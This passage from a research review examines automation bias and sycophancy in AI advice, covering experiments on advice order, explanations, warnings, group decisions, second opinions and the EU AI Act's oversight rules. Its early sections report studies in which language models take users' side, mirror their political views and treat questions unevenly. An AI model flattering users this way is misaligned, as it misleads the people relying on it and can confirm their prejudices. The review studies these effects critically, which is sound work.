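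Both inclusive conversations made participants less likely to see immigrants as a separate group, and those participants were also more willing to act on immigrants' behalf. The conversations had no significant direct effect on beliefs about the value of diversity or on whether people signed up for news from charities that help immigrants. The changes that Jeboda and colleagues highlight came from the inclusive conversations, not the divisive one. But the assistant argued for its assigned position whatever the participant thought, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an assistant agrees with someone who already dislikes immigrants.

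*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that conversations with a chatbot representing the other political side reduced hostility towards that side. In an analysis of 4,012 conversations, these chatbots stood out for contradicting stereotypes. They were not especially warm, and in one experiment a chatbot that discussed cats and dogs came across as more empathetic than they did. If contradicting stereotypes reduces hostility, an assistant that avoids contradicting its user would not have that effect.

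### What current models do

Sycophancy is common in the models that researchers have tested. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 forum posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 opening messages from their experiment's tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as the one in their experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

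Models may also agree more with a user when they have more information about that user. Researchers at Penn State found that a model mirrored people's political views more when it could accurately infer them from the conversation. A manager who has complained to an assistant about working mothers for a week might therefore get a different answer from one who asks with no earlier conversation.

These tests concern quarrels, economic choices and politics, so they don't measure how often current models confirm a stereotype about race, gender or origin. In *Beyond Isolation*, von Felten (2025) asked GPT-4-turbo to confirm that the political right was destroying democracy, then asked the same about the left. The model listed actions by the right that critics object to, but responded to the question about the left by asking what the user meant. One reply to each question from an old model is weak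 evidence. To look for uneven treatment, researchers could put the manager's question to current models many times, about new mothers and about new fathers, and compare how often each model agrees in the two cases.

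## Which features of the interface make the effects stronger or weaker?

A developer can have the program show the same advice at once or only after the person has decided, phrase it as an instruction or as information, and add reasons or a warning. These choices would make little difference if pairing one person with one machine were enough to cause automation bias. Researchers can test this by keeping the pair the same and changing one feature of the interface. Their experiments also show how much time and effort each feature takes and how much good advice people reject because of it.

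### Seeing the advice before or after judging

People who see a figure before making an estimate tend to start from it and adjust too little, an error called anchoring. People who record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer should find it easier to notice if that answer conflicts with the evidence. On this reasoning, a human-first protocol should protect people from wrong advice.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two experiments in which people judged defendants. The task was modelled on RisCanvi, a program that assesses the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment and then confirm or change it, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

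In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read about three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed either to guilt or to innocence. An AI then rated the probability of guilt as high or low, agreeing with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicting them in the third. Half the participants saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement once the rating was off the screen. The other half gave their own judgement first. The table shows how many were right in the third case.

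| Protocol | Own judgement | Confirming or changing the AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 37% | 34% |
| Human-first | 66% | 43% |

The gap between 66% and 37% shows that wrong advice did harm, but not that judging first protects people. In the human-first group, 66% were right before they saw the advice. After they saw it, only 43% were right, which was not significantly better than the AI-first group's 34%.

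Only 10 of 74 participants in the human-first group and 15 of 76 in the AI-first group adopted the AI's wrong answer. Participants could also choose a "medium" probability of guilt and, judging by the remaining figures, 32 and 35 did, respectively. The wrong advice mostly made people unsure of a verdict that the witnesses supported, so counting only those who ended up agreeing with the AI would miss most of the harm.

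The second experiment had 260 participants and used nine cases with clearer evidence. The AI was wrong in three cases, and participants gave their own judgements on a scale from 0 (low probability of guilt) to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, the average was 18 among people who had not yet seen the wrong rating and 28 among people who had. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. But the order again made no significant difference to the decisions people made with the rating in front of them. Only 31% of the human-first group and 30% of the AI-first group got all three cases right where the AI was wrong.

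Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, found an advantage for the opposite order in two experiments with medical professionals. In one, 12 radiologists looked for abnormalities in 240 knee scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Each radiologist worked in both orders. In the other, 44 cardiology residents and specialists diagnosed 20 ECGs with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time; 21 of them judged first and 23 saw the advice first. Some of the advice came with an explanation. The table gives the average accuracy of each group.

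| Readers | No advice | Human-first | Human-first, explained | AI-first | AI-first, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans, less expert | 77% | 84% | 73% | 81% | 83% |
| Knee scans, more expert | 81% | 85% | 80% | 85% | 86% |
| ECGs, novices | 45% | 63% | 67% | 83% | 82% |
| ECGs, experts | 66% | 68% | 69% | 82% | 82% |

AI-first protocols were significantly more accurate in both experiments, but for the knee scans the advantage appeared only when the AI explained its advice. Without explanations, the human-first protocol did as well or slightly better.

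The difference for ECGs is much larger, but it comes from comparing different people, and it is suspiciously large. The AI was wrong about 6 of the 20 traces, so even a novice who accepted all 14 correct diagnoses would have had to get 43% of the other six right to score 83%. Novices without advice were right 45% of the time. The AI-first novices would therefore have had to accept all the correct advice and be almost unharmed by the wrong advice. Seeing a diagnosis first may have helped them examine the trace, as Cabitza and colleagues suggest, but they may also have been better at reading ECGs to begin with. The researchers matched the groups for expertise but had no unaided diagnoses from the AI-first group to check whether their abilities were equal.

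Other results don't settle whether it is better to judge before seeing the AI's advice. Agudo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they judged both before and after seeing the algorithm's estimate. In Everett's trial, AI helped doctors whether they saw its advice before or after making their own judgement.

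### When fewer harmful switches mean lower accuracy

Reducing harmful switches can lower accuracy, because a person who resists wrong advice may also resist correct advice. In the tissue sample example, the person alone was right in 70 of 100 cases. The machine was right in 20 of the 30 disagreements, and the person gave way in 60% of them. The table shows what would happen if an interface change made the person more stubborn or more compliant.

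| Disagreements in which the person gives way | Harmful switches | Errors corrected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 6 | 73 |
| 60% | 6 | 12 | 76 |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 79 |

The interface in the top row produces the fewest harmful switches, and the one in the bottom row produces the highest average accuracy. A better interface would make the person more selective about when to give way to the machine. If they gave way in only 3 of the 10 cases where the machine was wrong but still in 12 of the 20 where it was right, they would make half as many harmful switches as before and score 79.

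The effect of stubbornness therefore depends on who is usually right when the person and the machine disagree. This may explain part of the conflict between the experiments. In Agudo's second experiment the evidence was deliberately obvious, so a disagreement usually meant that the AI was wrong. The novices reading ECGs were less accurate than their AI, so they had more to gain by deferring to it. The radiologists were about as accurate as theirs, so stubbornness should have made little difference to their scores. Consistent with this, the order hardly mattered when the AI gave no explanations.

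Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, in *Five Degrees of Separation*, offer formulas for choosing between the protocols. For the human-first order, they estimate

accuracy = H × A + [H × (1 − A) + (1 − H) × A] × R

where H is the person's accuracy alone, A is the AI's accuracy, and R is the share of disagreements that the person resolves correctly. The first term covers cases in which both are right. The expression in square brackets is the share of cases in which only one is right. If H is 70%, A is 80% and R is 60%, the pair should be right in 56% + 38% × 60%, or about 79% of cases. The formula assumes that the person and the AI make their errors independently, which is doubtful when both find the same cases hard.

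For the AI-first order, the formula uses whichever is larger, R or A, which gives 80% here. This assumes people who see the advice first do at least as well as the AI alone. In most experiments that allow a comparison, people with advice did worse than the AI alone. The formula therefore gives the AI-first order an advantage that people often fail to achieve.

The human-first order also takes more work, because it requires two judgements for every case, but it creates a record of how often the advice changes a diagnosis and in which direction. Despite their results, Cabitza and colleagues recommend using this order when a hospital introduces an AI system and at regular intervals afterwards, so that the hospital can notice if its doctors are losing skill or relying too much on the system.

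### Instructions and flags

The wording of advice can also change how much weight people give it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested whether a biased AI would do less harm if it flagged a risk and left people to decide what to do, instead of giving them an instruction.

Researchers recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man having a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

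Some participants decided alone, while others had advice from a language model, either an unbiased version or one that the researchers had trained to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Depending on the wording used, the model either recommended calling for police or medical help, or flagged some calls for risk of violence and showed nothing on the rest.

The table gives odds ratios. A ratio of 1.54 means the odds of calling the police were 54% higher for an African-American man than for a white man, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

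| Advice | Clinicians: African-American | Clinicians: Muslim | Others: African-American | Others: Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54* | 1.49* | 1.55* | 1.72* |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Without advice, neither clinicians nor other participants were significantly more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men, though they may have hidden a prejudice because the summaries stated race and religion openly. Biased instructions created a disparity in both groups' decisions, but biased flags did not, even though the model was equally biased.

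The flags worked because they influenced participants less. A biased instruction to call the police multiplied the odds of calling them by 2.82 for clinicians and 3.82 for non-clinicians. Biased flags multiplied the odds by 0.87 and 0.99, so participants effectively ignored them.

Ignoring the AI is a good response only when its advice is bad. Participants without clinical expertise did not measurably follow the unbiased flags either (odds ratio 1.18), so with the safer wording, sound advice lost its influence on them too. Clinicians did follow unbiased flags (odds ratio 1.57). Ignoring biased flags and following unbiased ones would be ideal, but each clinician saw only one kind of model, and each of these groups had only about 80 clinicians. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may have recommended the police so often that clinicians stopped finding it reasonable. If so, a model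 with a subtler bias might still influence them.

The experiment measured unequal treatment, not accuracy, so it doesn't show which wording led to better decisions overall. A hospital that wants staff to respond to a reliable alarm may reasonably prefer an instruction.

### Explanations that expose errors or make them persuasive

An explanation can expose an error if it contains something the user can check. A radiologist who sees that the AI based its diagnosis on a shadow outside the knee has a good reason to reject it. Similarly, the dermatology physicians working with CORA rarely gave up a right answer when they read its sources and found that they didn't support CORA's answer.

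Many explanations describe how the AI reached its answer without making the answer easier to check. A highlighted area on a scan shows which part of the image the AI used, but a radiologist who can't interpret that area learns little more. The explanation may still make the AI look competent, and undecided people may then accept its advice without any better reason to.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits. In five experiments with 731 people in total, participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how difficult the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much participants could earn. An explanation that made the answer to a hard maze much easier to check could reduce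 over-reliance. Mazes suit explanations unusually well because anyone can follow a marked path and see whether it hits a wall, while a diagnosis from an X-ray can't be checked that way.

#### The white-box paradox

Cabitza and colleagues use the term "white-box paradox" for explanations that make decisions worse or don't improve them. (A "black box" is a system whose workings users can't see.) In their knee-scan experiment, the explanation highlighted the regions that had most influenced the AI. For the ECGs, the explanation was a short text that participants believed the AI had written. A cardiologist had in fact written the texts and made 40% of them wrong or not quite relevant.

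Explanations had no significant effect on average accuracy in either experiment. But they made people who had judged first more likely to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one. In the ECG experiment, they also made people more likely to accept a correct diagnosis. Both effects would be expected if explanations made all advice more persuasive.

Among the radiologists, scores were lowest when they judged first and then saw explained advice. The less expert ones were right 73% of the time, down from 77% before they saw any advice, but there were only four of them, so the drop could be due to chance. The ECG readers had an extra opportunity to change their minds, because they saw the AI's diagnosis, revised their own, and only then saw the explanation.

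Jabbour's survey also found that explanations barely reduced the harm from biased predictions. The evidence that explanations do harm themselves, which would be a bigger problem, is less consistent.

#### Trust and responsibility

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues examined why explanations might increase harmful switches. They asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then showed them an AI's answer. They also showed 102 of the participants how much features such as the car's age had influenced that answer. The researchers altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and gave participants no feedback on their answers.

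On average, participants made 1.0 harmful switches and corrected 0.6 errors, so the advice left them slightly worse off. After the task, they answered a questionnaire about how clear they had found the AI's reasoning, how competent they thought the AI was, and how responsible they thought it was for the result.

After the researchers controlled for how much people trusted the AI and how much responsibility they gave it, those who found its reasoning clearer made fewer harmful switches but did not correct significantly more of their errors. However, people who found the reasoning clearer also tended to consider the AI more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more harmful switches. This increase was larger than the direct reduction, so people who found the reasoning clearer made more harmful switches overall.

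This is a plausible account of how a reason can both help and mislead, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations and not people's feelings about them. Someone who had often followed the AI might afterwards justify this by describing it as competent. The correlation between receiving explanations and making harmful switches was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a group of 200. The results are therefore better evidence about people who find an AI clear and competent than about the effect of adding an explanation.

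#### Advice split by type of data

Some AI systems combine several types of data, such as a scan and a patient's notes. An interface could show what the system concluded from each type, so users would notice when the conclusions conflict. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by asking 240 people to judge whether 16 used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced.

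GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times: once from the photographs, once from the technical details, and once from both. Everyone saw the combined verdict. Half the participants also saw the two separate verdicts, and half of each group saw written explanations. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement between the separate verdicts was therefore no guide to whether the combined verdict was correct.

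Participants treated agreement as confirmation anyway. The table shows how often they followed the combined verdict.

| Separate verdicts | Combined verdict | Followed it without seeing them | Followed it after seeing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Right | 71% | 80% |
| Agree | Wrong | 63% | 75% |
| Disagree | Right | 69% | 69% |
| Disagree | Wrong | 54% | 53% |

Seeing two matching verdicts made people follow both right and wrong advice more often. Seeing conflicting verdicts had almost no effect, though the designers of such an interface would expect a conflict to make people more cautious. The two verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes, so participants may have counted the same evidence twice.

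Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 70% to 75%. They did not significantly change how often people rejected wrong advice, which was 40% without explanations and 38% with them. Average accuracy rose from 62% with the plain verdict to 67% with both explanations and separate verdicts. Participants would have scored 75% by always following the AI, so following it more often tended to improve their scores.

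Participants caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with the richer interface, so the five-point rise alone doesn't show that it helped them understand the advice. With an AI less accurate than its users, the same rise in compliance would have lowered their scores. Conflict between a system's verdicts might also be more useful if it occurred mainly when the system was wrong, but Mishra and colleagues deliberately excluded that pattern.

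### Making people think first

Designers can also add cognitive forcing functions, which are features that make it harder to accept advice without thinking. The simplest requires the person to answer before seeing the AI's answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this approach in *To trust or to think*. Participants identified the ingredient in a meal with the most carbohydrate, so that they could replace it with something similar that contained less. Agudo and colleagues report that people who had to answer before seeing wrong AI advice did better than people who saw the advice first, and followed it less often, though they still followed some of it.

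This result favours the human-first order more than Agudo's own experiments do, perhaps because the tasks differ. A person who has named an ingredient can only keep or replace that answer, while Agudo's participants could retreat to a "medium" probability of guilt. Answering first may keep people from adopting the machine's answer but not from doubting their own.

Designs that require extra thinking can be unpopular. Buçinca's participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, and Cabitza and Natali expected the same problem with the deliberate inefficiency they recommended. If a hospital requires an initial diagnosis, a busy doctor can still type the first thing that comes to mind. The recorded judgement would then offer little protection, and the record of how often the AI changed people's minds would be misleading.

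### Warning people that the machine can be wrong

A warning is easier to introduce than a new protocol and can be added to almost any system. To work, it must make people check more, and those checks must find the errors. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) measured both in a hiring task.

In one study, 93 people, most of them psychology students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. An opening screen showed a program's ratings of the applicants, and participants could click through to pages about each applicant's education, abilities and personality. For each job, the program overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only on the pages about an applicant's background.

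A control group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. A third read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

| Average for each group | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
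|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on interview transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of own decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning led to some extra checking, but not to significantly better choices. For the second job, the significant increase was in the use of transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot about their personality. Participants didn't need these transcripts to find the planted errors, and a general warning doesn't specify what to check.

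People who read the warning were also significantly more satisfied with their decisions than the control group, although their decisions were no better. A warning could be worse than no warning if it makes people feel they have done their duty and leaves them less willing to reconsider.

Telling people they were responsible made no significant difference to how much they checked or how well they chose. They may already have felt responsible because they were taking part in an experiment, and professionals who expect a real audit might react differently. The task was also easy. On average, every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants, so no instruction could have improved their choices much.

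Kupfer and colleagues found that people who checked more chose better applicants. This doesn't prove that more checking would help everyone, because careful people may be better at the task for other reasons. The researchers suggest that employers occasionally plant errors in the software and point them out to staff who miss them. Staff would then experience a failure instead of reading about one, but no real applicant's outcome should depend on whether a recruiter catches a planted error.

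### Warnings against learning the machine's error

A warning might also stop people from repeating an AI's error in later decisions. Vicente and Matute tested this in three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), using their earlier task with dark and light cells. The AI again mislabelled one kind of sample every time, and participants later classified samples without its help.

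In the first experiment, Vicente and Matute told 64 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told 52 others that 80% were correct, and gave another 59 no figure. The first two statements mean the same thing, but the researchers expected the one about errors to make people more careful.

The students who read about the 20% error rate made fewer mistakes on the mislabelled samples than those who received no figure, but the difference was significant only in the second half of the round with advice. They did not do significantly better than the students who read that 80% of the advice was correct. These results don't establish the claim in the article's summary that emphasising errors worked better than emphasising accuracy.

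They also provide little evidence that the figures prevented learned bias. Once the AI was gone, the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they misjudged those samples. The groups also did not differ significantly on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. Students classified these in the direction of the AI's error 54% of the time without a figure and 45–46% of the time with one.

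At the end, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The true rate was 17%. Students who had received no figure guessed 22%, while those who had read about errors guessed 27% and those who had read about accuracy guessed 35%. An overall error rate doesn't show which recommendations are wrong, and the students who had received no figure followed the AI's errors the most even though their estimate was the closest.

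The second experiment, with 198 people, replaced the figures with a general warning about errors and bias in AI, and this did reduce the bias people acquired. In the third, 78 people read the warning but worked without an AI throughout, while 165 others had an AI's help, with or without the warning. The warning again helped somewhat, but people with the AI still made more errors than people who had never had it. It made no significant difference whether the AI mistakenly reported the disease or mistakenly ruled it out.

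A warning also has to leave people willing to accept good advice. Vicente and Matute cite experiments by Kim and Song in which any information about an AI's performance, whether framed as errors or accuracy, reduced trust and made people less likely to accept its recommendations. That effect is useful when people trust an AI too much, but unhelpful when they already overrule good advice.

### Awareness in European law

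Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, these people must be able to remain aware of automation bias, meaning that they may rely on the system automatically or too much. They must also be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it.

High-risk uses include recruitment, credit decisions and some court work. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for such uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

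The experiments give modest support for warning people about the AI. A general warning reduced the errors people learned from a biased AI, and Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions after an explicit warning. But Kupfer's participants chose no better after a warning, and Vicente and Matute's warned participants still did worse with a biased AI than people without one. None of these experiments followed professionals who see the same warning every working day, which makes it easy to ignore.

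The article's other requirements may therefore matter more. Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision, so a developer might try to comply by adding a notice about automation bias and an override button. A recruiter who understands automation bias can still reject a good applicant if the program has misread the applicant's degree and the screen shows only a score.

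## Do groups or extra advisers do better than one person with one machine?

Changing the interface still leaves one person deciding with one machine, so researchers have to add people or advisers to test whether that arrangement is the problem. If the criticism made in 2021 is right, a group should follow a machine's wrong advice less often than a person alone would, and should also reject its good advice less often.

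### What a fair comparison holds constant

In a fair comparison, the group and the individual judge the same cases with equally accurate machines. The group's members are about as able as the people working alone, and everyone has the same amount of time. The 2021 geography quiz did not meet these conditions.

Even a fair comparison can mislead if it measures only accuracy, because groups have an advantage over individuals even without a machine. Suppose three people are each right in 70% of cases and make their errors independently. All three are right in 34% of cases and exactly two are right in another 44%, so a majority vote is right 78% of the time, even with no discussion. A group with a machine could therefore be more accurate than an individual with the same machine while being just as easily misled by it. To find out whether pairing one person with one machine causes automation bias,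 researchers also need to count how often individuals and groups follow wrong advice.

"The same time" is also ambiguous, because it could mean elapsed time or total working time. Four people who spend three minutes together on one puzzle use twelve minutes of working time, and they could have solved four puzzles in those three minutes by working separately.

### A pilot and a co-pilot

In an early comparison of individuals and pairs, Skitka reused the flight simulation in which students had followed most of an aid's wrong instructions. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. Over four flights, the aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In the pairs, both students watched the instruments, but only the pilot steered and pressed the buttons.

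Adding a second person could reduce errors, because two people should notice more than one, or increase them, because people often make less effort when they share a job. Skitka cites an experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen when they worked in threes as when they worked alone.

On average, the students made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. A second person made no significant difference to either figure. Skitka gives only combined averages for solo pilots and pairs, so the size of any difference is unknown. With 48 solo pilots and 48 pairs, and wide variation among them, she could easily have missed a difference of half an error.

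Skitka also gave each co-pilot 75 two-digit multiplication problems to represent their other work, such as navigation and communication. This was realistic, but it means she tested the effect of a distracted second person, not of someone whose only job was to check the aid. A co-pilot also had only ten seconds to notice a mistake and alert the pilot before the gauge returned to normal.

The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Students who learned that they could check the aid's instructions made an average of 3.84 commission errors, and those who learned that they must check them made 3.31. A third group, which also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, made 2.59, significantly fewer than either other group. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no effect.

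Explaining the errors prevented about a third of commission errors, while a second person had no detectable effect. But the explanation did not reduce omission errors, because a missing alert gives people no instruction to check and so no reason to look at the gauges at that moment.

### Groups judging defendants

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment centred on discussion, which had played little part in the simulated cockpit. The researchers asked 326 people online to predict whether defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. Participants saw a short profile of each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that several American states have used.

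Ninety-three participants decided alone. The others formed 92 groups, which discussed each case in a text chat until they agreed. After practising with feedback, each individual or group judged six defendants from a pool of 30. COMPAS was correct for about 57% of the pool.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 53% | 68% |
| Under-reliance | 37% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

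Groups followed COMPAS's wrong predictions 15 percentage points more often than individuals did, and its right predictions 13 points more often. They were more willing to follow COMPAS but no better at telling when it was right. Because COMPAS was right only slightly more often than it was wrong, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and the difference in accuracy between groups and individuals was not statistically significant.

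A more accurate program would have made the groups look much wiser, even if they had behaved no differently. If COMPAS had been right 80% of the time, and people had followed its right and wrong predictions as often as they actually did, groups would have scored about 67% and individuals about 60%.

#### The machine in the conversation

Judging by the chat logs, groups may have followed COMPAS more because many of them started by discussing its prediction, which an automatic message stated at the beginning of each chat. Some people opened by simply agreeing with the prediction. Others gave their own reasons and then cited the prediction as support.

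Groups also used the program to settle disagreements. In one group, a member thought that a man who had stolen a car might reoffend, and another thought he would not. A third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." But in another group, a member objected to the prediction because the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and persuaded the others.

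Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups follow the machine when everyone is unsure and overrule it when one member is confident. Consistent with this, groups that correctly overruled a wrong prediction were more confident than individuals who did so (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). But the chats are only examples, so they don't show how much of the extra over-reliance came from using the machine as a tiebreaker.

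The experiment's rules probably encouraged groups to use the program this way. Groups had to agree before they could move on, and 43 of the 92 had only two members because others had dropped out or stopped responding. Two people who disagree have no majority, so following the program's prediction is an obvious way to finish the task. A panel of three that could decide by vote would need the prediction less.

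The comparison was also not fully random. The researchers had assigned 22 of the 93 individuals to groups, but moved them to the individual condition when no group formed within five minutes. During practice, people in the two conditions were about equally accurate and relied on COMPAS about equally, so the moves are less likely to explain the results.

#### A smaller racial gap

Individuals were right about 48.4% of Black defendants and 62.4% of white defendants, a gap of 14 points. Groups were right about 56.9% and 58.7%, a gap of 1.8 points. This is surprising because COMPAS was biased and groups followed it more than individuals did. Among defendants in the pool who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly predicted reoffending for 44% of Black defendants and 11% of white defendants.

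The smaller gap is weak evidence that discussion reduces social prejudice. It was the only one of seven fairness measures on which groups and individuals differed significantly (p = 0.028). The gap was smaller partly because groups did worse than individuals on white defendants. Equal shares of Black and white defendants had reoffended, but groups predicted reoffending about 8 percentage points more often for Black defendants, almost the same as the 9-point difference for individuals.

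### Teams solving logic puzzles

The best evidence for groups comes from Natali and colleagues, who gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles, with three minutes for each. Everyone spent the first minute answering alone. Then 22 of the students saw the AI's advice and had two minutes to make a final decision by themselves.

The others worked in teams of four. AI-first teams saw the advice and discussed the puzzle for two minutes. Group-first teams discussed it for a minute and agreed on an answer, then saw the advice and had one more minute. The AI's scripted answers were right for 13 of the puzzles, including the first nine.

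| | Members' first answers, pooled | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the AI | – | 69% |
| AI-first teams | 58% | 79% |
| Group-first teams | 50% | 75% |
| AI alone | – | 68% |

Teams also showed significantly less automation bias, measured by harmful switches. They refused good advice about as often as individuals did, so their advantage was not just a greater reluctance to take advice. Critics of pairing one person with one AI adviser would predict this result.

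But the experiment was very small. The article reports six teams, but its averages of 2.71 women and 1.28 men per team fit seven, and its statistical tests imply three AI-first and four group-first teams. The teams beat individuals by one or two puzzles out of 19, so a single brilliant member could account for much of the lead. Neither kind of team did significantly better than the AI alone.

The measure of automation bias may also favour teams. An individual's starting point was one person's answer, an AI-first team's was four people's answers weighted by each person's confidence, and a group-first team's was the answer its members had agreed on. An answer that several people support is harder to overturn, so some of the teams' resistance may come from having more people, just as a majority vote is more accurate than one person.

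In Natali and colleagues' group-first teams, where the steps can be separated, errors fell more in the step with the AI's advice than in the step with discussion alone. Across 76 answers, pooling the members' first attempts gave 38 errors. A minute of discussion reduced these by 6, to 32, and the AI's advice and another minute of discussion reduced them by 13, to 19. Some of the 13 may be due to the extra time. These figures don't support their conclusion that discussion with other people seems to improve performance more than anything else.

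Group-first teams were less prone to automation bias than AI-first teams but more likely to refuse good advice. Their final accuracy was four points lower, though it had started eight points lower. Natali and colleagues suggest that a team may defend an answer it has already agreed on, and that a minute was too short to reconsider. With so few teams, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

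### Why the group experiments disagree

| | Skitka | Chiang and colleagues | Natali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Monitoring instruments | Predicting reoffending | Solving logic puzzles |
| When people saw the advice | During each event | Before judging | After answering alone |
| Could a member prove the machine wrong? | Yes, within seconds | No | Usually |
| Groups followed wrong advice | About as often | More often | Less often |

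The type of task may explain much of the conflict. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can show the rest of the group the solution, and they can check it even if they could not have found it themselves. One good member can therefore protect the whole group from a wrong answer. But nobody can prove that a defendant will stay out of trouble, so a group has to settle for the opinion that seems most convincing, which may be the machine's.

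In the flight simulation, the instruments always showed the right answer, but someone had to look at them at the right moment. Adding a person who is busy with arithmetic does little to make that more likely.

The order of steps could also explain part of the difference. Natali's students had all committed to an answer before they saw the advice, so a dissenting member had their own answer to defend. Chiang's participants saw the prediction first, and some may never have formed their own view. The two experiments differ in both task and order, so we can't tell from them which matters more.

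On this account, a second pathologist would help with a disputed tissue sample if the two could look at the image together and recount some of the cells. A second person would help less with a bail decision, where neither can check the answer. These are predictions, because none of the three experiments compared professionals working alone with professionals working together.

### A second opinion for the person who decides

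Bringing in a group for every decision is expensive. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) left the decision to one person and added a second adviser. In their first experiment, 428 people online judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was correct on 15 of them. Some participants also saw another person's answer for every review. The researchers varied how often this second adviser agreed with the AI, from 30% of reviews to about 77%.

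The second opinions reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance, and accuracy didn't change significantly. Among participants whose second advisers usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. The AI was right on 15 reviews and wrong on 5, so each person gained about 0.6 correct decisions by resisting more of its wrong answers but lost about 0.9 by rejecting more of its right ones. At those rates, second opinions would have improved accuracy only if the AI had been right less than about two thirds of the time.

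The second advisers weren't very good, which also helps explain the result. Based on how often they agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong, I estimate that those who agreed with it most were right about 72% of the time, and those who agreed with it least about 42%, which is worse than guessing. A second opinion from a competent colleague might help more.

Half the participants also finished the whole experiment in under three minutes, though the 20 reviews came to at least 5,600 words. They can't have read the reviews carefully, so they probably relied on the advice more than someone making a real decision would.

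#### Whose second opinion?

A second experiment, with 516 people, used the same second opinions but attributed them either to a person or to another AI. The label did not significantly change how much participants relied on the first AI, so they were responding to disagreement rather than showing prejudice against a second machine. Participants were significantly less accurate in two of the four conditions with second opinions than in the condition without them.

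#### Second opinions on request

The third experiment had 336 participants, some of whom could request a second opinion. Ideally, they would have asked mainly when the AI was wrong, but most of them never asked. Those who asked at least once, and whose second advisers usually agreed with the AI, requested an opinion for 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right, so they were hardly selective.

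Lu and colleagues compared these 31 people with similar participants who had no access to second opinions. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% in the comparison group, with no significant increase in under-reliance. This is the most encouraging result in the three experiments, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of people who chose to ask. The researchers matched participants on characteristics such as age and education, but people who ask for another opinion may also be more careful in ways the matching didn't account for. Among everyone who had the option, under-reliance still rose and accuracy did not significantly improve.

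### Panels of AI advisers

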